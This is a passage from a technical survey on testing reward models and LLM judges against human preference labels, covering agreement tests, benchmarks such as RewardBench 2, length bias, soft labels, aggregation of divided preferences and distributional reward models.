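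The Alt-Test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. Its successor, AltRA-Test from Omar and colleagues, removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how agreement changes, repeating this on many resampled sets of items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the gap between human alpha and 1. In the MultiPref dataset, human alpha is 0.28, so the gap is 0.72 and alpha with the model included must stay above about 0.21.

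Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at reading sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating persuasiveness, where the best result was a drop in alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 when a model's label replaced one human label.

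One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but most preference data doesn't have right answers.

Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random starts to pass. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall short of 0.2, including one of text-to-image pictures at 0.12 and one of videos at 0.04. The 70–30 example also falls short, since 58% agreement gives an alpha of 0.16 when the two answers are equally common overall. For many image preferences, a pass would therefore mean only that the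 model's labels are no worse than human labels that agree little beyond chance.

Omar and colleagues suggest two stricter versions of the test for when the aim is to represent different opinions. One runs the test separately within each group of annotators. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were treated as one group, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

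The other, stricter version of the test also fails a model that raises agreement too much. In the 70–30 example, replacing one of three people with a proxy that always picks the majority's choice raises average agreement from 58% to 66%, and alpha from 0.16 to 0.32. The ordinary test would pass this proxy. The stricter one allows alpha to change by only 0.084 in either direction, so it would fail the proxy, which hides the minority's view.

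### Whether better scores mean better trained models

Fidelity tests are inexpensive substitutes for a training run. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) say that the gold standard is to train a model with each reward model and see how the trained model performs, but that this is too expensive to do routinely. They therefore built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checked its scores against a set of real training runs.

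The benchmark has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared responses from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and 32 sampled responses to each. On the harder prompts in the first part, a panel of LLM judges had the highest accuracy, 68.6%. The best trained reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. These scores are excellent if the highest achievable accuracy is near 70%, but that limit is unknown because each pair has only one vote.

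Frick and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked preferred responses from this set, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each model's picks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models' responses blind, casting 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Spearman correlation, ranking chatbots | Arena score of the model it trained |
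|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (the original model)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
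| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The gap between the best trained model and the original is 38 points, which means people would choose the trained one about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Of the measures computed on the human votes, accuracy best predicted the outcome of training. Spearman and Kendall correlations predicted almost nothing, so a developer should not rely on them. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the model trained with it was no better than the original.

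Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy, reaching a correlation of 0.80 with Arena score. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only nine reward models and one policy. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true one from about 0.3 to 0.96. They also tried several ways of combining the categories before finding the best.

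*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. Each prompt comes with several responses, usually one good and three bad, so a random guess scores 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

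In the 2025 results, the LLM judge Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 77.2%, and the best trained reward model scored 76.7%. The hardest domain was following precise instructions, where the best score among the leading models was 55.3%. Programs, language models and the researchers themselves decided which responses were right, and most domains concern correctness more than taste, so these scores are not rates of agreement with people. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came sixth with 75.8%, despite its poor accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes.

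RewardBench 2 scores predicted well how useful a reward model would be for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, used each of 113 reward models to select among them, and scored the selected responses on seven standard benchmarks. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. However, six of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers, so the correlation mainly shows that reward models that are good at identifying correct answers in one test are also good at it in another.

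RewardBench 2 scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 17 different reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on a set of benchmarks. Training with very weak reward models gave poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 raised the average to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

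Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy belonged to the Tulu line. Both lines come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and share a tokenizer, so they differ only in their later training. That difference was enough to cause a large drop in performance, which remained when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty. Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

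They did not test reward models from completely unrelated families, because PPO is awkward to run when the policy and reward model have different tokenizers. The effect may also be weaker with DPO, which trains the policy on the reward model's choices but not its scores. In the Preference Proxy Evaluations experiment, a Llama policy scored 1204 when trained with a reward model from the unrelated InternLM family and 1176 when trained with one built on Llama 3.1.

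### Contested responses in INFINITY-CHAT

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed human data for testing proxies where people's opinions differ. Its main finding is that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were versions of "time is a river". They also wanted to know whether the models that judge such answers still do so well when several are good.

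The INFINITY-CHAT dataset contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Human labels cover 50 of these requests. For each one, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of responses, with 25 people judging each response or pair. This gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons, or 31,250 labels in total. People often disagreed, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across all the options.

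Jiang and colleagues then scored the same responses with 56 language models, six leading reward models and four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. For the language models, they used how predictable the text was under each model as the score. They calculated each scorer's correlation with the average human rating, first on all the responses and then on two kinds of subset. One kind contained responses of similar quality, selected by removing those with unusually high or low ratings. The other contained the responses on which people disagreed most. For the pairs, they compared differences in score and chose the subsets in a similar way. Correlations fell substantially in both kinds of subset, and other ways of choosing the subsets gave the same result.

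They conclude that the scorers are poorly calibrated where opinion is divided. This may well be true, but the falling correlations are weak evidence for it, because a correlation falls whenever the range of quality narrows. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is

1 / √(1² + 1²) = 0.71

Now take a subset in which the human averages vary half as much, while the errors stay the same size. The correlation becomes

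0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45

The reward model is exactly as accurate about each response as it was before.

Choosing similar responses narrows the range of average ratings by design, and choosing contested ones probably does too. A response can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, so strong disagreement keeps the average nearer the middle. Likewise, the average preference in a contested pair is close to zero. Sampling error adds to the problem, because even an average of 25 ratings is slightly off, and small errors matter more when the real differences are small.

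A fairer test would split the 25 annotators into two groups and check how well one group's averages predict the other's within the same subset. If they also predict poorly, the responses are hard to rank. The problem is the reward model if one group's averages still predict the other's but the reward model's scores don't.

The study also can't show whether a proxy predicts how opinion is spread, despite what its conclusion suggests, because it compares scores with average ratings. A response that everyone rates 3 and one that half rate 1 and half rate 5 have the same average, so a proxy that scored them identically would do perfectly on this test. Jiang and colleagues chose averages deliberately. They are concerned that a reward model will score one of two equally popular answers much higher, and so train a policy to give only that answer. A more direct check would compare the reward model's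 score gaps on pairs that people rate equally with its gaps on pairs where people clearly prefer one. The ties domain in RewardBench 2 does roughly this for questions with several correct answers.

The developer could use the 25 labels to test directly whether a proxy reproduces divided opinion, which matters most for reward models that output a distribution instead of one score. But if 15 of 25 people prefer A, the true share could still be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the developer would have to pool many pairs.

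### Probing for biases

A reward model can get a good accuracy score partly through shortcuts. Lee and colleagues suggest that their reward model's disagreements with people may come partly from known biases towards length, style and superficial fluency. These biases are hard to see in ordinary tests because people share them to some extent.

A simple check for length bias is to compare the reward model with a rule that looks only at length. Preference Proxy Evaluations includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, favours the longer response. It agreed with 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, more than five of the 13 trained reward models. On prompts with checkable answers it averaged 46%, and on one set of coding problems it scored 31%. Length thus predicted human votes better than it predicted correctness. One of the five reward models it beat was OffsetBias,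 which was trained on data designed to reduce such biases. OffsetBias did well on the checkable answers, and the model trained with it ranked fourth in the experiment, so a reward model that ignores length may lose some accuracy on human votes and still be useful.

The developer can also split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. The judge described earlier disagrees with human labels one time in five, always in favour of the longer response. If people prefer the longer response in half the pairs, this judge agrees with them on 100% of those and only 60% of the others. A judge that made the same number of errors at random would score 80% on both. The developer can split pairs by style in the same way, for instance by whether people chose the response with more headings and bullet points.

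Editing responses can separate length from quality, which splitting the data can't fully do because longer answers are often better. Adding a paragraph that repeats what the response already covers should not raise its score, and making one fact wrong should lower it. To train their reward models, Li and colleagues automatically made edits that introduce an error. In a caption describing two brown horses beside a red fence, for example, the fence became blue. The author, style and number of words stay the same here, so only the error can explain a change in score. However, about a third of their edits made the caption roughly 5% shorter, which is enough for a reward model to learn something about length.

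They also trained a reward model without such controls, teaching it to prefer captions written by people over captions that a model had written for the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would give about 50%, and when choosing among several captions it favoured those with more hallucinations. They attribute these results to the reward model learning how human and machine captions differ in length, style and authorship as well as in accuracy.

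An LLM judge may also favour its own outputs or those of related models. To measure this bias, the developer needs human labels for the same pairs, because the outputs from the judge's family may really be better. If people choose that family 50% of the time and the judge chooses it 60% of the time, the ten-point difference is the bias. Adding a judge from another family helps to show whether the difference comes from favouring related models or from a style that all the judges like. For any LLM judge, the developer should also show each pair in both orders, because a preference that changes when the outputs swap places doesn't reflect their quality.

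## Whether a reward model can represent divided preferences

If 70% of people prefer response A to response B and 30% prefer B, a calibrated Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the same whoever is on each side, and whether the minority finds A slightly dull or deeply offensive. A single score for A also cannot show that its ratings fall into two separate clusters.

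With three or more outputs, the scores can even get the percentages wrong. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 70–30, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.847. But score gaps add up, so if A is 0.847 above B and B is 0.847 above C, then A is 1.694 above C, which implies that 84% of people prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores predict 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C, so all three predictions are wrong. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of people who each follow a different Bradley–Terry model.

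### How hard labels erase the split

In practice, developers lose most of the information about a split in preferences when they turn scores into training labels. Each label records only which response scored higher, so a 70–30 split produces the same label as a 100–0 split.

To see what this does to DPO, let h be the difference in implied reward between A and B under the policy, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. A hard label for A gives the loss −log σ(h). A soft label keeps the split:

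loss = −0.7 log σ(h) − 0.3 log σ(−h)

The negative slope of each loss with respect to h gives the upward push on h, which is 1 − σ(h) for the hard label and 0.7 − σ(h) for the soft label.

| h | Implied share preferring A | Push from hard label | Push from soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | −0.18 |

The hard label never stops pushing, while the soft label stops at the true split and pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

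Soft labels are easy to produce. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests converting a reward model's score gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. With an LLM judge, a developer can average repeated verdicts, ask for a number, or read off the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. But a soft label is only useful if the probability is calibrated, and a judge may give the same verdict ten times out of ten on a question that divides people.

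Human datasets with one label per pair also contain hard labels, but they lose much less information about how people disagree. If a random person labels each of a thousand pairs that split 70–30, about 300 of the labels will favour the minority's choice. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice would produce none. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that labels drawn at random from people's votes give the same expected loss as soft labels. A developer can therefore get the same advantage from a reward model by drawing its labels at random, choosing the majority's option 70% of the time in this example.

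Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures that many people have classified. They scored classifiers by how well their probabilities predicted people's votes, with lower scores better. Soft labels scored 0.510, labels redrawn at random on each pass through the data scored 0.505, and majority labels scored 0.728. Accuracy was between 85.7% and 87.0% for all three, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the damage from majority labels. Keeping the same random labels for 50 passes at a time worsened the score from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the network memorised them. Preference tuning usually makes only a few passes, so memorisation may be less of a problem there.

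Majority labels can still be the better choice when questions have right answers. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on MultiPref with majority labels and with soft labels. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, majority labels gave 75.9% accuracy and soft labels 71.7%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, soft labels did better, with 59.3% against 57.1%. The difference in calibration was larger. On those votes, the model trained on soft labels had a Brier score of 0.236, while the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3 instead, soft labels again gave the better Brier score, but at 0.267 it was also worse than a constant 50%. A developer who wants soft labels from a reward model should first check its probabilities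 on the intended data.

A small β makes a policy tuned on soft labels favour the preferred response much more strongly than the labels imply. If the soft label gives A a 70% chance of being preferred to B, β is 0.1, and the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the policy that fits the label produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. The implied reward still reflects the disagreement, but users would almost never see B.

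### What pooled comparisons add up to

Even perfectly calibrated labels don't settle how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or how they understood the instructions. They prove that with hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an output to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on average utility, which measures how much people value each output.

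| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

If everyone picks the output they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though B has the higher average value. The labels would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000 instead of 10.

The example depends on people choosing without error. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with these values, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time because their preference is weak, while the 40% would almost always pick B. A would then win only 44% of comparisons. How consistently people choose therefore gives some information about how strongly they feel, but not much once the preference is strong. Someone who values B five points more than A already picks it 99.3% of the time, so a gap of ten points would raise that rate by less than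 one percentage point.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. By voting, they train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

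Developers should not necessarily maximise average utility, because doing so requires a common scale for different people's feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules often agree anyway. They rank outputs identically if people's tastes vary in the same way for every output, which may be roughly true when annotators differ only by random error.

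Training directly on human comparisons has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO on pooled human pairs also ranks responses by Borda count, so the problem is no reason to prefer human labels to a reward model. They also show that the ranking depends on which outputs are in the dataset. In one example, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. If the third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the response DPO ranks first changes from the second to the first, even with unlimited data.

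Borda count can also favour an output that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one group loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium length. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and the medium ones have 1, yet DPO ranks medium first because 50.3% of choices favour a medium summary over either alternative.

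Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding close copies of an output to a dataset can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. Chatbots tend to repeat themselves, so a dataset of sampled outputs could easily contain such copies. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to outputs that resemble others in the dataset.

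In general, no loss function can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people, two outputs and unlimited comparisons, any algorithm can end up arbitrarily far from the average reward. Developers therefore have to get the missing information by collecting data differently. Shirali and colleagues find that linking just two labels to the same unnamed person lets a developer estimate how much tastes vary and partly correct DPO. Developers can also ask annotators how strong each preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 and found evidence that stronger judgements from some annotators predict agreement from another, but it does not establish that the steps on the strength scale are equal.

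### Reward models that output a distribution

A distributional reward model gives each output a range of possible scores. Designs differ mainly in the shapes that range can take.

A Gaussian head predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A contested output can have a high mean and a large spread, where a Bradley–Terry model could only shrink the gap. But comparisons alone do not fix the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

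Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per response, which record whether its quality clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In simulations, this method recovered both the mean and the standard deviation. For models trained on HelpSteer3, the extra labels raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 60.9% to between 61.4% and 63.0%. The labels came from another reward model or an LLM judge, and the comparison models did not have this supervision, which may explain the improvement. A single scorer set both labels for each response, so the spread the model learned need not match disagreement among people.

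A Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent preferences split into two camps. A categorical head can represent such a split because it assigns a probability to each value on a fixed grid, though a coarse grid loses detail. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* uses this design to represent the preferences of a crowd. A quantile head predicts the scores below which given percentages of judgements fall, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Wang and colleagues note that its predictions can cross, so that the 20% mark falls below the 10% mark, and that they are unstable at the extremes.

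Siththaranjan and colleagues tested Gaussian and categorical heads on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They removed the record of which standard applied, then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. The categorical model did so for 32.1% when they used its average score, but for only 13.4% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With that bottom 1% score, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The score reduces harmful choices because an answer with a high average can still have a low bottom 1% if it does badly on one of the two standards.

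An alternative is to train several ordinary reward models and treat their votes as those of a population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that prefer A matches the share of people who do. In the earlier example of three answers, a model with a weight of 0.7 that ranks them A, B, C and another with a weight of 0.3 that ranks them C, B, A together reproduce the 70–30 split on all three pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close to calibration, with an average squared error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of models, although finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard.

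In experiments, the reward-model ensembles matched how people's preferences split better than the best possible single reward that always predicts one winner. This baseline is weak because it treats every split as 100–0, which a calibrated Bradley–Terry model does not. The ensemble members also need not correspond to real groups, because infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same percentages. The ensembles' main advantage is that a developer can tune a separate policy on each member, then show users several answers or pick a policy at random for each request, so that minority views appear in the outputs.

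### Diffusion reward models

The most flexible head uses a method from image generators. Wang and colleagues introduced it in September 2026. They removed the scoring layer from an existing reward model, FsfairX, and froze the remaining 7.5 billion parameters. The frozen model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network of about 12 million parameters then refines random noise over ten steps into a reward that depends on those numbers. Repeating this from 32 different starting points gives 32 rewards, which form the predicted distribution. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for FsfairX.

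During training, the program adds a known amount of noise to a real rating, and the small network learns to predict that noise. The main version learned from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the loss skips any attribute for which an example has no rating. A second version learned from 273,000 preference pairs. Pairs have no ratings, so Wang and colleagues gave each preferred response a made-up score one point above the rejected response's and added a Bradley–Terry loss. Contested pairs get the same made-up scores as unanimous ones, so this version can learn about disagreement only from similar pairs with opposite labels.

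Wang and colleagues compared the main version's distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. Their baseline was a global prior, which predicts the same overall mix of ratings for every response. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

| Attribute and model | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
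| Correctness, diffusion | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, global prior | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 points, which is 22% lower than the prior's but still a large error on a five-step scale. The other two measures compare the share of each rating and ignore how far apart the ratings are. Half the L1 distance is the share of the prediction assigned to the wrong ratings, which was 45% for the diffusion model and 51% for the prior. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a handful of ratings per response gives only a rough estimate of opinion.

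For correctness, the global prior did better on two of the three measures. A model would produce this pattern if it predicted roughly how good a response is but not how people's ratings spread around that level. Such a model could also achieve much of the improvement in Wasserstein distance without representing disagreement. Putting the same fixed spread around an ordinary reward model's score would show how much of the advantage remains.

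The model's predicted distributions are only loosely related to human disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that the predicted helpfulness ratings formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses where people's ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% where they differed by at least two, and 63.2% where people gave both low and high ratings. If a developer used separate clusters to flag disagreement, only about 53% of the flagged responses would have human ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43.5% of responses picked at random.

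One likely reason is that the training data have a single set of ratings for each response. When similar responses have different ratings, the network cannot distinguish disagreement between people from a difference in the responses that it failed to detect. The sampling settings that rank responses best also seem to distort the distribution that the network learned. Wang and colleagues use strong guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the text at each step. In principle, less exaggeration and more steps should give samples closer to the learned distribution. However, accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls from 65.6% to 57.6% without the exaggeration, and with 100 steps instead of ten it falls to 49.4%.

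### How much the distribution improves decisions

A distribution could still be useful if it showed when not to trust the reward model. Wang and colleagues had their model skip the 30% of decisions about which it was least certain. On pairs from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% on harmlessness. When the model chose among several answers to questions with checkable solutions, the improvement averaged 2.8 points. The helpfulness figures imply that the model was right on only about 64% of the pairs it skipped, so the skipped pairs were indeed harder for it. But an ordinary reward model can also skip pairs with close scores, and Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it is unclear whether the distribution adds anything beyond the score gap.

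When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average ranked uncertain responses lower. This improved results in all nine settings, but by less than 0.4 percentage points in each. In the largest setting, with 32 candidates, the score rose from 57.6 to 57.8.

They also used the model as the reward in PPO training of Tulu 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 judging the results. The MT-Bench score rose from 59.4 to 74.8, compared with 73.6 with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM, another scalar reward model. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the three tuned policies scored 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. The 1.2-point advantage over FsfairX on MT-Bench is small, and the Arena-Hard scores are all close to zero. More importantly, PPO used only the average of the 32 samples, so the policy never received information about disagreement. The experiment suggests that the diffusion head may produce a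 slightly better average score, but it provides little evidence about the value of the distribution.

### Asking a language model how people will divide

Developers could also prompt an ordinary language model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking for a percentage gave a better correlation with human disagreement than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from many people.

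Writing out some reasoning first improved conventional chat models' predictions on contested items in 70% of comparisons. But DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason at length on problems with verifiable answers, did better than their conventional counterparts in only 18%. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the R1 models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional models took people's different backgrounds into account. They suggest that training on questions with one right answer encourages the R1 models to reason this way.

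That explanation is plausible, but the test on contested items favours any model that predicts a near-even split. Ni and colleagues included only items where the minority was between a third and a half of annotators, so a constant guess of 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, the best of the prompted models was off by an average of 18. ModernBERT, a small model they fine-tuned on human labels, was off by only nine. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2, the correlation between its predicted disagreement and the actual disagreement was 0.003, so it had apparently learned to predict something near the middle for every item.

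The prompted models did better on the random sample, but the highest correlation was still only 0.23, so a developer could not rely on any of these models to predict which pairs of chatbot responses would divide people. Disagreement was easier to predict for hate speech, where a fine-tuned model reached 0.55 and the best prompted one 0.46. Newer models may do better, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work in which the spread of language models' labels varied from model to model and only partly matched human disagreement.

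### Reward models for groups and individuals

When people split 70–30, a reward model can identify who is in the 30% only if it has information about the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* describes several models that use this information. Jury Learning predicts how each person would vote from the text and learned profiles of individual annotators and their demographic groups. The developer chooses the make-up of the jury whose verdict counts. DEM-MoE uses specialised components for demographic groups to capture views associated with combinations of traits. DisCo predicts disagreement for individual responses, items and whole populations.

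Other methods tailor the reward to a user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and conditions both the reward model and the policy on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats different groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off.

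In the example where 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a personalised system could give each person the answer they prefer. The developer would not need to decide whether the minority's strong preferences outweigh the majority's weak ones. If everyone has to receive the same answer, the developer still has to make that decision, but using separate reward models at least makes it explicit.

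Divided preferences may be the clearest case for using a reward model over training directly on human labels. Shirali and colleagues designed a version of DPO that would maximise average utility if every type of user labelled every pair. But it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can make consistent use of the rest. Separate reward models can learn from all the data, but one must be trained and stored for each type.

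It is hard to decide how to divide people into groups. Halpern and colleagues point out that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Narrower groups leave less data for each reward model, and a model for every individual risks creating echo chambers. A developer who relies on broad groups should therefore check that each group's reward model predicts the choices of people left out of its training data better than a single model for everyone does.

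## Building a preference dataset with reward-model labels

A developer who uses a reward model to label pairs still has to choose the prompts, generate the outputs and decide which outputs to compare. These steps can matter more than the training loss. RankDPO, which Karthik and colleagues posted in October 2024 and presented a year later at ICCV, a computer vision conference, is a good example because the team tested several of the steps separately. Its dataset, Syn-Pic, contains 232,000 images made from about 58,000 prompts.

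### Choosing prompts

Karthik and colleagues reused the prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, which made their dataset easy to compare with the human-labelled original but, they acknowledge, limited its range of subjects. A developer with a product is better off taking prompts from the product's users. Researchers who only want to test a method can use much narrower sets. For two of its tasks, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) combines 45 animals with three activities to make prompts such as "a dog washing the dishes", and uses 500 pictures for each prompt.

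A developer has to score a few outputs to find out which prompts produce more useful pairs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, collected five responses to each prompt from different language models and had an LLM judge score them from 0 to 9. They then kept the prompts whose scores had a variance of 1.5 or less. For example, they would keep a prompt with scores of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, which have a variance of 0.4, but drop it if the 7 were a 2, which would raise the variance to 6.4. Policies tuned on low-variance prompts did better on every benchmark than policies tuned on the rest. They also scored an average of 2.2 points higher than policies tuned on prompts that two LLM judges had rated as high quality.

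He and colleagues think low-variance prompts teach fine distinctions, while higher-variance prompts mostly expose obvious errors. But low variance may also mean that all five responses were good, and the team's later experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

### Sampling candidate outputs

The candidates can come from the policy, other models or both. The policy's outputs contain its current mistakes, and other models may produce better outputs than the policy can. Syn-Pic has one image per prompt from each of four generators: SDXL, SD3-Medium, Stable Cascade and PixArt-Σ.

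To test this mix, Karthik and colleagues built a second dataset from SDXL alone, varying only the random seed, and tuned SDXL on each dataset. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 67 words, the score for following the prompt rose from 74.7 before tuning to 78.4 with SDXL's own pictures and 79.3 with the mix. Visual quality rose from 0.72 to only 0.74 with SDXL's own pictures, compared with 0.81 with the mix. Apparently SDXL can learn to follow prompts from its own successes and failures, but it needs better-looking pictures from elsewhere to improve its style.

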